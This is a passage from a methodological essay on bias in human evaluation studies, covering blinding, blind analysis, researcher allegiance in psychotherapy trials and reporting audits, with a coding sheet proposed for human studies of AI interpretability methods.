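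When raters correctly guess which method produced a paragraph, researchers can ask them why. "It was the clearer one" suggests they noticed its quality, while "it listed words" suggests they recognized its style. Researchers can also compare guesses among paragraphs that someone else gave the same score. If raters still identify the method, they are probably recognizing its style. This second check is more reliable because raters can't always explain their judgments, as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings showed.

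Asking raters to guess the group can itself do harm. Born notes that it encourages people to think about which group they are dealing with, and that medicine's CONSORT guidelines don't recommend testing participants' blinding this way. Raters should therefore guess only after submitting all their scores. Alternatively, a separate group can guess, which shows whether the outputs contain tells without affecting the people whose scores count. Indices near zero in both arms, from enough raters, are good evidence that blinding held. A high index is a reason to look for tells, but not to discard the scores.

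### Blind analysis

In 2015 the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis, in which analysts settle their methods before they can see the true results. Parts of particle physics and cosmology already treated it as essential. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that a computer holds the real results but shows analysts a version altered by random noise, a systematic shift or scrambled labels. After seeing the true results, analysts can do more work, but they have to report it as "post-blind" and therefore less credible.

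*Blind Analyses*, a set of physics lecture slides, describes an early blind analysis by Frank Dunnington, who was measuring the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. The formula included an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington used a nominal value of 340 degrees throughout the analysis and measured the true angle only after finishing everything else. Until then, he couldn't tell whether a correction moved the result towards the value he expected.

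The inventor of ClearPath could create a false finding by choosing which of her four outcomes to present as the main one after seeing the results. If the methods are equally good and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one outcome significantly favours ClearPath is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome chosen in advance.

If a colleague only renames the methods "1" and "2", the inventor will assume that the leading method is hers if she is sure that ClearPath is better. The colleague can disguise the methods better by tossing a coin for each participant and swapping the two names on heads. Any lead in the disguised data is then due to chance. Participants who gave every explanation a 7 or finished in two minutes still stand out, so the inventor can decide whom to exclude without knowing whether it helps ClearPath. Adding a hidden number to every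 ClearPath score also works for some measures, but on a seven-point scale a rating of 7.6 would reveal that the scores had been changed.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends dividing the work between a data manager, who disguises the data, and an analyst, who sees the real outcome only after settling on a final analysis plan. It presents this as a complement to preregistration. The analyst can respond to problems that a plan written before the data exist may not cover, such as a rating scale on which almost everyone chose 6 or 7.

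Medical researchers objected that blind analysts might not notice that a treatment was harming patients. MacCoun answers that a separate, unblinded team can monitor safety. mathbabe's *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015) questions how the method would work in ordinary data science, where analysts explore the data first and then form a story about what they see. Scrambled names hide any unexpected pattern that connects a method to an outcome, so analysts can look for such patterns only after the blind is lifted. This is a small drawback for a study like ClearPath's, because the researcher knew her main question before she recruited anyone.

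Blind analysis can't repair data already biased by how the inventor ran the sessions or scored the paragraphs. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analytical technique can reliably correct for such bias.

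## Researcher allegiance

Allegiance to ClearPath could have influenced every choice its inventor made before recruiting anyone, such as which filter to use. Blinding the people who run, score and analyse a study comes too late to affect those choices. Psychotherapy researchers have argued about this problem since the 1970s, because the people who test a therapy have often developed it.

### A "wild card" in comparisons of therapies

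The psychologist Lester Luborsky raised the issue of researcher allegiance in 1975, according to *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Maddox and Berle, 2024). In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999) examined 29 studies that compared therapies. They rated the researchers' allegiances from the published reports, from colleagues who knew the researchers well, and from the researchers' own answers. Each rating correlated significantly with which therapy did better, and together the three explained 69% of the variance in outcomes.

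That percentage describes variation between studies, not between patients. Some studies find therapy A much more effective than therapy B, while others find no difference or find B more effective, and the researchers' allegiances would predict most of that variation. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) still cited the figure in a paper on threats to the replicability of psychotherapy research.

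The estimate is probably too high. Fitting three ratings to 29 studies inflates it a little, and a standard correction lowers it to about 65%. A bigger problem is that the researchers and their colleagues gave their ratings after the studies were over, so someone whose trial had favoured cognitive therapy might have preferred it because of that result.

### How to measure a preference

Most later studies code allegiance from the published report, a method called reprint analysis. One common scale runs from 0 to 5. A trial scores 5 if its authors developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, 4 if they only developed it, and 1 if they merely explained it more fully than the alternative. Maddox and Berle scored each therapy in a trial on seven items. A therapy gains points if, for example, an author developed it or its therapists received more training. It loses points if the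 researchers removed ingredients from its manual or forbade therapists to respond as they normally would. The difference between the two therapies' scores shows which one the researchers favoured.

Reprint analysis can only detect what authors put in print, so it can miss that an apparently neutral author is a former student of the therapy's developer. Even if coders don't see a trial's results, the authors had usually seen them before writing the introduction, so a warm description of one therapy may be a consequence of its success. Maddox and Berle report that Berman and colleagues checked this in 1985 by comparing researchers' current papers with their earlier ones. The signs of allegiance did not differ significantly, which suggests that most preferences came before the results.

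Asking researchers about their allegiance could reveal beliefs they never publish. However, Yoder (2019), in the protocol for such a survey, warns that it can't capture unconscious preferences and that the word "allegiance" has a bad reputation, which may discourage people from answering. Colleagues may notice a preference that the researcher doesn't, but they may also guess it from the researcher's published results. In the review by Luborsky et al., researchers' ratings of their own allegiance agreed only moderately with their colleagues' ratings.

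### How strong the association is

A much broader estimate comes from Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, who pooled 30 meta-analyses. The average correlation between allegiance and outcome was 0.262. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance:

0.262² ≈ 0.069

Allegiance therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation between studies' results, a tenth of the 1999 figure. The correlation did not depend on how the meta-analysts measured allegiance.

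An allegiance effect that explains 7% of the variance in results can still matter. If half of all researchers prefer therapy A, half prefer B, and each therapy wins half of the studies, a correlation of 0.262 means that the researcher's preferred therapy wins 63% of the time. The effect on the size of A's lead over B depends on how much that lead varies between studies. If its standard deviation is 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation between patients, A's average lead is 0.16 higher among researchers who prefer A than among those who prefer B.

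The association was larger in meta-analyses by researchers who believed in allegiance bias. Their own allegiance may have influenced how they selected and coded studies. They may also have chosen to study areas where the problem was worst.

Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, compared allegiant trials with other trials in the same meta-analysis, across 30 meta-analyses. The 240 trials tested a therapy against a control such as a waiting list, usual care or medication. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in allegiant trials (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations on the usual conversion. The difference varied a good deal, and allegiant trials found smaller effects in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses.

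The ratio rose to 2.39 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.99) when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, though this estimate comes from only six meta-analyses. The ratio was 0.64, with an interval that included 1, when an author showed weaker signs of allegiance, such as advocating a therapy someone else had developed. A researcher who tests their own method therefore seems a greater risk than one who only favors one of the methods.

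Even an average effect of 0.15 can determine the result of a close comparison. Goldberg and Tucker's *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders* found that mindfulness treatments outperformed other therapies by 0.13 standard deviations across 60 comparisons. It found no evidence of an advantage in studies where allegiance was absent or balanced.

### Whether researchers simply prefer what works

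A correlation between allegiance and outcome does not show which causes the other, as *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* notes. Researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works. That therapy would then do better in a fair trial too, and correcting for allegiance would remove a real difference.

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested whether allegiance predicts results only because researchers prefer treatments that work better. They collected 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which they took to be equally effective. If that explanation were correct, allegiance should not have predicted which treatment did better in these comparisons, but it explained 12%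 of the variance, a correlation of about 0.35.

The test depends on the versions being equally effective. If one is slightly better and researchers have noticed, some of the association could still be due to that difference. The results of the 29 comparisons also varied little, so 12% of their variance is small in absolute terms.

Another approach is to compare trials by researchers with opposite allegiances. Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, assembled 19 pairs of such trials. Both trials in a pair compared the same two therapies for the same disorder, but each team favoured a different therapy. If one therapy is truly better, it should do better in both trials. They counted a pair as evidence of bias if both teams found their own favourite superior, or if one did and the other found a tie. Ten of the 19 pairs met this criterion.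 Zimmerman's (2021) dissertation, *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, on which the article draws, reports that five of the seven most closely matched pairs met it, and that true differences in efficacy best explained a minority of the 19.

Chance can also produce this pattern. If allegiance has no influence, both trials in a pair have the same probabilities of favouring A, favouring B or ending in a tie. Whatever those probabilities are, the pattern will occur in at most a third of pairs on average, or about six of 19. At that maximum rate, ten or more of the 19 pairs would show the pattern about 6% of the time. The result supports the bias explanation but is not conclusive.

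The dispute is partly about what counts as bias. Suppose the developer of a therapy trains her own therapists for weeks but only gives the therapists in the other group a manual to read. Her therapists' patients may recover faster as a result. That difference would be real, but it would come from the training, so a clinic that trains all its therapists equally well shouldn't expect to see it.

Dragioti and colleagues' results fit this account. In trials that did not check whether therapists delivered the treatment as designed, allegiance multiplied the odds ratio by 1.54. In trials that did check, the figure was 0.99, although the interval (0.62 to 1.56) is wide enough to include a considerable effect. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), a meta-analysis of 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD, similarly found that allegiance predicted outcomes more strongly in studies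 with weaker methods. If researchers merely preferred treatments that work, it is not obvious why better methods would weaken the association.

### Reviews that found little or no effect

Maddox and Berle found no allegiance effect in trials of cognitive processing therapy, a structured treatment for PTSD. In the 17 trials that compared it with another active treatment, the therapy's advantage was only 0.07 standard deviations larger for each additional point of allegiance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.19).

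However, there was little allegiance to study, since the therapy's allegiance score averaged only 0.88 points higher than its competitor's. At 0.07 per point, allegiance would account for about 0.06 of the therapy's average lead of 0.25. At the upper limit of 0.19 per point, it would account for 0.17, or about two-thirds of the lead. The review is therefore good evidence that allegiance doesn't explain the whole lead, but it can't rule out a substantial effect.

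Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, analysed 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, such as client-centred therapy, with other approaches. Most of the studies' researchers favoured the other approach. Schünemann and colleagues expected this to put humanistic therapies at a disadvantage, but allegiance had a significant effect in only two of five comparisons, and these did not include the primary comparison, which was of symptoms at the end of treatment. They concluded that there was no clear evidence of an effect.

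Schünemann and colleagues' estimates are less reassuring than their significance tests. At the end of treatment, the other therapies outperformed humanistic therapy by 0.32 standard deviations in studies with allegiance against it and by 0.13 in the rest. The difference of 0.18 was not significant (p = 0.14), but the difference of 0.21 at follow-up barely was (p = 0.044). In all five comparisons, the estimated gap between therapies was smaller in studies without allegiance against humanistic therapy. Many of these comparisons use the same studies, so they are not independent, and Schünemann and colleagues tested so many factors that some significant results could be due to chance. Still, an allegiance effect of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations would fit both these results and Dragioti and colleagues' larger analysis.

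*Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) reports a large trial that found no allegiance effect. Investigators with different allegiances tested three treatments for binge eating at several sites, and the treatments' relative success did not depend on the site. But the investigators worked together and trained the therapists carefully, which left their preferences little room to influence the results, so the trial is better evidence that researchers can prevent allegiance bias than that the bias is rare.

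### How a preference changes a result

An easy way to make a treatment look good is to compare it with a poor one. Researchers may do this unintentionally, because someone who doesn't believe in a therapy may not know what a good version of it looks like. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* found that differences in how well the two treatments were conceived partly explained why allegiance predicted the outcome. Only about half of the humanistic treatments in Schünemann and colleagues' studies met their lenient definition of a genuine therapy, which required, for example, trained therapists or an established manual.

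Training and enthusiasm can favour one side even when both treatments are sound. In the trials of cognitive processing therapy, Maddox and Berle found that the most common signs of allegiance were authorship of the therapy, supervision by its authors and additional training. Having the same therapists deliver both treatments equalises skill, but Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, point out that the therapists may prefer one treatment. However, *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions*, a review of new parenting programmes, notes that a developer's involvement helps ensure that trainers deliver a programme as intended.

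Researchers also choose what to measure. *Self reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* compared patients' reports with clinicians' ratings in 91 trials that used both, and found smaller effects in the patients' reports. A researcher who picks clinicians' ratings as the main outcome can therefore expect a larger effect. Researchers can also choose which outcomes to report after seeing the data. Some studies in the review of parenting programmes left out some of the scales they had used, possibly because those scales showed no benefit.

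Lenient scoring is the mechanism with the best direct evidence, which comes from the medical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. Many of those assessors had no personal stake in the treatment, so an inventor who scores her own method may be more lenient than they were.

Finally, researchers may not publish results that disappoint them. Suppose two methods are equally good, and many inventors each run an unbiased study with a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations but publish only when their own method comes out ahead. The average published lead will be about 0.16 standard deviations. This is close to the allegiance effect that Dragioti and colleagues found, so selective publication could in principle produce the whole effect.

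It is hard to say how much researcher allegiance contributes to inflated estimates in practice. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026) contrasts a conventional estimate of therapy's effect on depression, 0.72 standard deviations, with an average of 0.18 after one statistical correction for publication bias. The correction assumes that small trials show larger effects because unsuccessful ones remain unpublished. But small trials may also offer more intensive treatment, in which case the correction removes part of a real benefit. Trials may also go unpublished for many reasons besides their researchers' allegiance.

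### What blinding can't prevent

Blinded raters prevent lenient scoring, and blind analysis stops researchers from choosing an outcome because it favours their method. Neither can fix a poor comparison treatment, unequal training or a one-sided selection of tasks, because researchers make these choices before there are any data to blind. Therapists know which therapy they are delivering, as *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* acknowledges, so blinding can't make them equally committed to the therapies being compared. Blinding also can't keep allegiance from influencing whether a study is published, because researchers decide that after the blind has been lifted.

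The ClearPath study could therefore be perfectly blinded and still mislead. Suppose that ClearPath and highlighting are equally good on average, but that ClearPath's true lead over highlighting varies between filters with a standard deviation of one correct prediction. If the inventor tries five filters and runs her study on the one that suits ClearPath best, its expected true lead there is about 1.2 correct predictions. Blinded raters and analysts would report that lead accurately, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that ClearPath is better in general.

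Random assignment doesn't help here either, because it makes the two groups of participants comparable but doesn't do the same for the two methods. A reader has to check how the researcher chose the filter and how much work went into the older method, and the paper may not mention either.

### How rarely trials disclose allegiance

In *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015) checked 1,198 trials and found signs of allegiance in 793 (66%). Only 25 of those (3.2%) mentioned allegiance, and only one controlled for it. Another 263 trials gave too little information to judge.

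The 66% figure depends on a broad definition of allegiance that counts 88 trials whose authors had only explained one treatment more fully than the other. Under a stricter definition, which requires an author to have developed the therapy, 532 trials (44% of the total) qualify. Disclosure was also rare among these trials, with only 16 mentioning allegiance.

Meta-analyses did somewhat better. Of the 146 that the researchers checked, 25 reported allegiance and six assessed its effect. By comparison, 107 disclosed other potential conflicts of interest, so most authors were used to making such statements. Dragioti and colleagues suggest that many researchers may be unaware of the problem, and that those who are aware may disagree about whether it is a bias. There is also no standard way to measure allegiance.

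### From therapies to computing methods

All of these figures come from psychotherapy, but an allegiance effect doesn't require a therapist. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, discuss evidence that the effect may extend to actuarial risk assessment, which uses a fixed procedure to estimate, for example, how likely someone is to reoffend. A computing method is also a fixed procedure, and its inventors usually choose the baselines (the older methods they compare it with) and run the test themselves. They therefore resemble the therapy developers who also trained the therapists, the group with the largest effect in Dragioti and colleagues' analysis.

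A baseline that has had little tuning is like a poorly delivered therapy. Suppose that either explanation method lets people correctly predict 16 of the filter's 20 decisions after months of tuning, but only 13 after an afternoon of it. The inventor has spent months on ClearPath and an afternoon on highlighting, so her study will show ClearPath ahead by three decisions, entirely because of the tuning. Inventors can also choose models and tasks much more freely than therapists can choose disorders, so they have more chances to find a favourable test.

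The argument that researchers prefer what works applies differently to new methods in computing. A new method has no earlier published trials, but its inventor has probably tried several versions and kept the one that did best, which gives her some reason to believe in it. Those trials show only that the method works on the tasks she used. If she then tests it on similar tasks, her confidence and her result both come from the same narrow range of tasks.

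Other parts of the psychotherapy evidence don't apply to AI safety studies. Software shows every participant the same explanation, so its inventor's enthusiasm can't affect delivery the way a therapist's can. This protection is weaker when people deliver part of the method, such as by teaching auditors to use a tool or arguing in a debate. Lenient scoring is also less of a risk when outcomes are objective. When inventors release their code, another team can run the same method on new tasks far more easily than it could reproduce a therapist's skill.

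The size of the effect doesn't carry over to computing studies either. The correlation of 0.262 measures allegiance's contribution to the variation between therapy studies, where the true differences between treatments are often small. If computing methods differ more in quality, allegiance could explain a smaller share of the variation and still add just as much to each inventor's result.

Dragioti and colleagues' comparison would also be difficult to repeat in computing. They had to exclude nine meta-analyses because every trial in them was allegiant, which left no independent results for comparison. A new computing method is often in the same position because only its inventors have tested it. The paper that introduces a method usually also reports its first test, so readers can at least see who invented it, but they can't tell how the method would have done if someone else had chosen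 the baseline and the tasks.

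## How often other fields report these controls

Researchers who run therapy trials rarely disclose their allegiance, and researchers in other fields often do not report other controls. The evidence comes from reporting audits, in which people read or search a sample of papers and record what the researchers wrote about their studies.

### Psychology

In their 2012 article on expectancy effects, Klein and colleagues coded 346 experiments from two leading journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. A second person recoded 85 of them, and a third settled disagreements.

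The coding was lenient. For example, a bare mention of informed consent counted as describing how the study was presented to participants. A large proportion of the experiments still failed. In studies not run online, most authors didn't make clear whether an experimenter was present during the session. Most authors also didn't report asking participants what they thought the study was about, even when the study involved deception. Klein and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the researchers had taken precautions such as a double-blind procedure.

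They also counted terms such as "demand characteristics" and "experimenter bias" in the second journal from 1965 onwards. Use of these terms peaked in the 1970s and was fairly low again by the 1980s. One likely reason for the decline is that computers took over many of the experimenter's tasks. But this should reassure readers of a study only if its authors report that a computer gave the instructions.

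### Human–computer interaction

Researchers in human–computer interaction, like safety researchers, often test their own new methods on people. Some figures on order control in this field come from *PLanet* (Bielicke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a programming language for describing experimental designs. To find published experiments to try the language on, the team searched the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of two conferences, CHI and UIST, for terms related to user studies and experimental design.

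| Conference | Papers with any of the terms | Within-subjects | Counterbalancing | Latin square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI | 755 | 471 | 294 | 107 |
| UIST | 101 | 78 | 64 | 20 |

The categories overlap, so the table doesn't show how many within-subjects studies balanced their order. If no paper uses both balancing terms, at least 70 CHI papers (471 − 294 − 107) mention a within-subjects design but neither term. If every paper that mentions a Latin square also mentions counterbalancing, the minimum is 177 (471 − 294).

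Some of those papers controlled order in another way. In one of Bielicke and colleagues' examples, 201 people each experienced ten Japanese pronouns in a random order. That is a sound control, but a search for "counterbalance" would miss it. The search can also wrongly count papers that use the word only when discussing someone else's experiment.

Even an explicit report of counterbalancing can be ambiguous. Bielicke and colleagues gave six researchers a written description of a published experiment and asked them to reconstruct the design. Four treated it as having one variable, while the other two counted both the interface and the writing task as variables.

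Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023) read papers instead of searching them for words. For *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, they drew random samples of 118 papers from CHI 2017 and 127 from CHI 2022. Seven coders applied 45 criteria, and their agreement averaged about 96% on papers coded by two of them. A paper met a criterion if any of its studies did.

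Reporting improved on 18 of the criteria. The share of quantitative papers with public analysis code rose from 1% to 10%, and the number of preregistered papers rose from zero to seven (6%). In both years, about 81% of the relevant papers clearly explained the study design, such as how participants were grouped. This criterion is the closest to order control, and none covers method names, blinding or allegiance. The coders considered order in their own work, using a Latin square to rotate who checked whose coding.

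Other audits in this field focus on statistics. For *Small, Medium, Large?* (2025), Ortloff, Martius and colleagues used an AI model to extract effect sizes, participant numbers, confidence intervals and p-values from 1,692 quantitative CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023. They also cite an earlier count, which found that only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many participants a study needs.

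In *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, Groß (2020) used software to recompute p-values in 114 papers and found that half reported incomplete results. Groß lists randomisation and blinding among the reasons to trust a study, but checked only the papers' statistics.

In *Statistical Significance Testing at CHI PLAY*, Vornhagen, Tyack and Mekler (2020) coded 119 papers from a games conference. Seven justified their sample size and one was preregistered. In 40 papers, the coders could not tell from the text whether researchers had removed any participants from the analysis, and they recorded this as a separate answer. They dropped some questions, such as whether researchers had switched their main outcome after seeing the data, because a reader can't answer them without knowing the original plan.

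An audit of pilot studies, the small trials that researchers run before a main experiment, is more relevant to the choices that allegiance can influence. The inventor of ClearPath could use a pilot to find the filter and messages on which her method does best. Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"*, had an AI model classify 904 CHI papers that used the phrase. Only 22% gave detailed findings from the pilot, and 6% reported no findings. Among papers that described how the pilot affected the main study, the most common effects were changes to the study design or the task.

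These percentages are rough. A person checked some of the model's labels for where in the paper the pilot appeared, and only 53% to 73% were right, depending on the category. The amount of detail the authors gave is probably no easier to judge.

### Language technology

In language technology, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, wanted to repeat earlier experiments in which people judged the output of language systems, and asked the experiments' authors for information missing from their papers. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept 116 after removing unsuitable ones, such as those that would cost too much to repeat.

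Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers contained enough public information to repeat the experiment. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of participant in 37. Belz and colleagues cite Howcroft and colleagues, who commented on such gaps in 2020.

They then emailed the researchers behind all 116 papers. Only 39% replied, and 20 supplied enough to continue. Those who replied but couldn't help usually said that they had left the post, often a graduate student's, and that nobody had kept the files. For some experiments, even a long correspondence didn't establish whether the researchers had randomised the item order.

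Belz and colleagues selected six experiments to repeat and found flaws or errors in five, so they abandoned their original plan. Six is too few to estimate how common such flaws are, particularly since these experiments came from the minority of researchers who had kept good records. Experiments by researchers who never replied may be worse.

Even with good documentation, researchers repeating a study sometimes need help from the people who first ran it. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a human evaluation of a tool for detecting translation errors, with help from the original researchers.

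### Explainable AI

Checking how well human studies control for bias first requires finding out which papers contain one. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) did this for explainable AI in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on the subject in the Scopus database. A narrower search for terms such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" left 253. Three people scored each of these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 contained a human study, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

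The 0.7% is a minimum, because nobody read the 18,001 papers that the narrower search excluded. That search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required "human", "user" or a similar word directly before one of a short list of words, such as "test", "trial" or "feedback". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that reported "a user study with 200 participants" would count as having no human study unless it also contained a matching phrase.

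Ticona and colleagues measured how much the choice of search terms can affect the number of papers found. Their search for "pilot study" returned 1,098 full papers. Adding "preliminary study" would have brought in another 237 (22%), and adding "initial study" another 206 (19%).

Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only from 0.7% to 7%, but the error may be larger. They cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five included an evaluation with users. Two smaller surveys they cite found user tests in 8 of 25 papers and in none of 23. These surveys cover different subjects and venues from Suh and colleagues' sample, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 0.7% and 20% suggests that the keyword search missed many studies.

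Checking a random sample of the excluded papers would give an estimate of how many human studies were missed. If someone read 200 of the excluded papers and found human studies in ten, the best estimate would be about 900 missed studies, seven times the number that Suh and colleagues found.

The first search was also limited because it required either a word such as "interpretability" very close to "AI" or "machine learning", or the abbreviation "XAI". A paper on interpretable features in a language model might meet neither condition, so the result is weak evidence about interpretability research in AI safety.

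Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues read, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many didn't disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors, so readers can't judge whether participants had a motive to praise the method. Some researchers compared their explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic. Suh and colleagues don't count how often these last two problems occurred.

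### What the audits leave out

| Audit | Sample | Main things counted | Closest to a control for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 346 experiments | Experimenter's presence, what participants heard about the study | Checks on what participants suspected |
| Bielicke and colleagues | 856 papers | Terms for experimental designs | Counterbalancing, Latin squares |
| Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues | 245 papers | Ethics, open materials, statistics | Preregistration |
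| Ortloff and colleagues | 1,692 papers | Effect sizes, participant numbers, p-values | None |
| Groß | 114 papers | Complete and consistent statistics | None |
| Vornhagen and colleagues | 119 papers | Hypotheses, sample size, statistics, open data | Preregistration |
| Ticona and colleagues | 904 papers | Place and detail of pilot studies | None |
| Belz and colleagues | 116 papers | Participants, judgments, training | Order of items, for a few experiments |
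| Suh and colleagues | 253 papers | Whether there was a human study | None |

None of these audits counts how often researchers hid the methods' names, blinded their raters or tested a method they had invented. The audits also don't examine AI safety research, so they can't show how common the controls are in that field.

Convenience probably explains much of the pattern. Software can find a p-value or the number of participants, and a coder can confirm in a minute that a link to the data works. But a coder may have to study screenshots to find out whether participants saw the name of the new method, and has to know who invented what to recognise allegiance. Auditors have also focused on reforms that their fields were already debating, such as open data and ethics review. For example, *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) covers statements of ethics approval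 at a visualisation conference.

### Why "not reported" differs from "not done"

A paper that doesn't mention blinding may still have used blinded raters, so an auditor who records that they weren't blind could be wrong. Payments to crowdworkers show how reporting can differ from practice. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) found that the share of crowdsourcing papers disclosing such payments at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, when the organisers introduced a checklist that asked about payment. It is unlikely that so many researchers began paying their workers that year, and most had presumably been paying all along without reporting it.

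The same checklist included a question about ethics review, but disclosure rose only from 18% to 19%. Most of the studies may have had no review, or the authors may have overlooked the question, and the papers alone don't show which.

Treating silence as a "no" can change an audit's result completely. Suppose that the authors of 40 studies say the following about their raters:

| What the authors report | Studies |
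|---|---|
| Raters were blind | 10 |
| Raters were not blind | 4 |
| Nothing | 26 |

Of the 40 studies, 10 report that raters were blind, 4 report that they were not, and 26 don't report either way. The true share with blind raters could therefore be anywhere from 25% (10 of 40) to 90% (36 of 40). Counting the 26 as not blind gives 25%, while leaving them out gives 71% (10 of 14). Neither figure is a good summary unless the number of studies that don't report blinding is given with it.

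If a paper doesn't mention blinding, that is still some evidence that its raters weren't blind, because blinding makes a study look better and researchers who used it have a reason to say so. How strong this evidence is depends on how fully people in the field describe their methods. Suppose half of all studies have blind raters, and researchers whose raters weren't blind never mention blinding. If 90% of those who used blind raters report it, only 9% of the studies that don't mention blinding had blind raters. If 20% report it, the figure is 44%. In a field where half the papers leave the number of participants unclear, as Belz and colleagues found, the omission is weak evidence, but it is stronger in a paper with a 30-page appendix on its procedure.

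A reader deciding how far to trust a result faces the same risk of bias whether a control is marked "not reported" or "not done". The two labels differ in what they imply about the researchers and in the possible remedies. Released code or an email to the researchers may show that an unreported control was used, whereas an omitted control requires a new study.

### Six questions for safety studies

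A coding sheet for human studies of safety techniques can cover what these audits leave out. It has six questions, each answered "done", "not done" or "not reported".

| Question | What counts as "done" |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers randomise or counterbalance order? | Chance or a balanced plan decided the order of methods, the side of the screen or who spoke first |
| Did they hide the methods' names? | Participants and raters saw neutral names or none |
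| Were raters or judges blind, and did anyone check? | They didn't know the condition or the favoured answer, and the researchers tested whether they could guess |
| Did authors or colleagues take part? | At least one served as a participant, judge or rater |
| Did the method's inventors run the test? | The people who ran or designed the study include an inventor of the method |
| Did the researchers preregister the study? | A public, dated plan existed before the data |

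"Not done" requires evidence, such as a statement by the authors or a screenshot with a button marked "Ours". If the paper doesn't give enough information to tell, the answer is "not reported". For the questions about colleagues and inventors, "done" means a source of bias was present, but for the other four, it means a control was in place.

The sheet includes order because it can bias a comparison and is very easy to randomise. Researchers may balance one kind of order but neglect another. For example, an inventor who randomises which side of the screen each method appears on, but always presents her own method second, has controlled for position but not for practice effects. The answer therefore has to state which kind of order it covers.

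There is a separate question about names because balancing the order doesn't cancel the effect of a label. Hiding the names may not be enough to keep raters blind, so the question about blinding also covers whether anyone checked that they were. Judges in debate studies can see the format, so for them the question is whether they knew which answer was correct or which format the researchers hoped would win.

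Authors and colleagues are likely to know the hypothesis and may want the project to succeed. Sometimes researchers have little choice but to rely on them, because few outsiders have the skill to audit a model.

For papers that introduce a new method, the answer to the question about inventors will nearly always be "done", so it won't distinguish much between them. The question is still worth asking because blinding can't remove an inventor's influence on the choice of tasks and baseline.

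Preregistration lets readers spot a late change to the main outcome, but it doesn't guarantee that the researchers followed their plan. In the one preregistered paper in Vornhagen and colleagues' sample, the methods and tests sometimes differed from the plan without explanation. "Done" for preregistration therefore means only that readers have a plan to compare with the paper.

The sheet has no question about sample size, because a small sample causes random error rather than bias and other audits already cover it. It also gives no total score, because the same omission can be harmless in one study and serious in another. For example, failing to hide method names is a bigger problem for clarity ratings than for predictions of a model's output.

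## What human studies of interpretability controlled for

The tables below apply the coding sheet to seven experiments in which people judged features inside a model. These come first because raters' hopes can influence a rating more easily than a count of correct predictions. Four of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and show how researchers worked then, and three are from 2026. Studies of prediction, decisions and auditing come after the tables, because the choice of task and the people involved matter more in those studies than the raters do.

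This selected sample of studies includes some of the best-known SAE experiments and favours papers that describe their raters, so it probably makes the field look more careful than it is. Most papers on explainable AI seem to include no human study. The keyword search by Suh and colleagues found one in only 0.7% of explainable AI papers.

### How people rate a feature

A feature is active on only some text. The rater sees excerpts where it is active, with the active tokens (words or parts of words) marked, and often a list of the tokens it makes the model more likely to write next. She looks for one explanation that covers all of this, then judges how well it fits. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a feature that is active on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, and that makes the model more likely to write more base64. The neuron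 (a single unit of the network) most closely correlated with that feature also responds to computer code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

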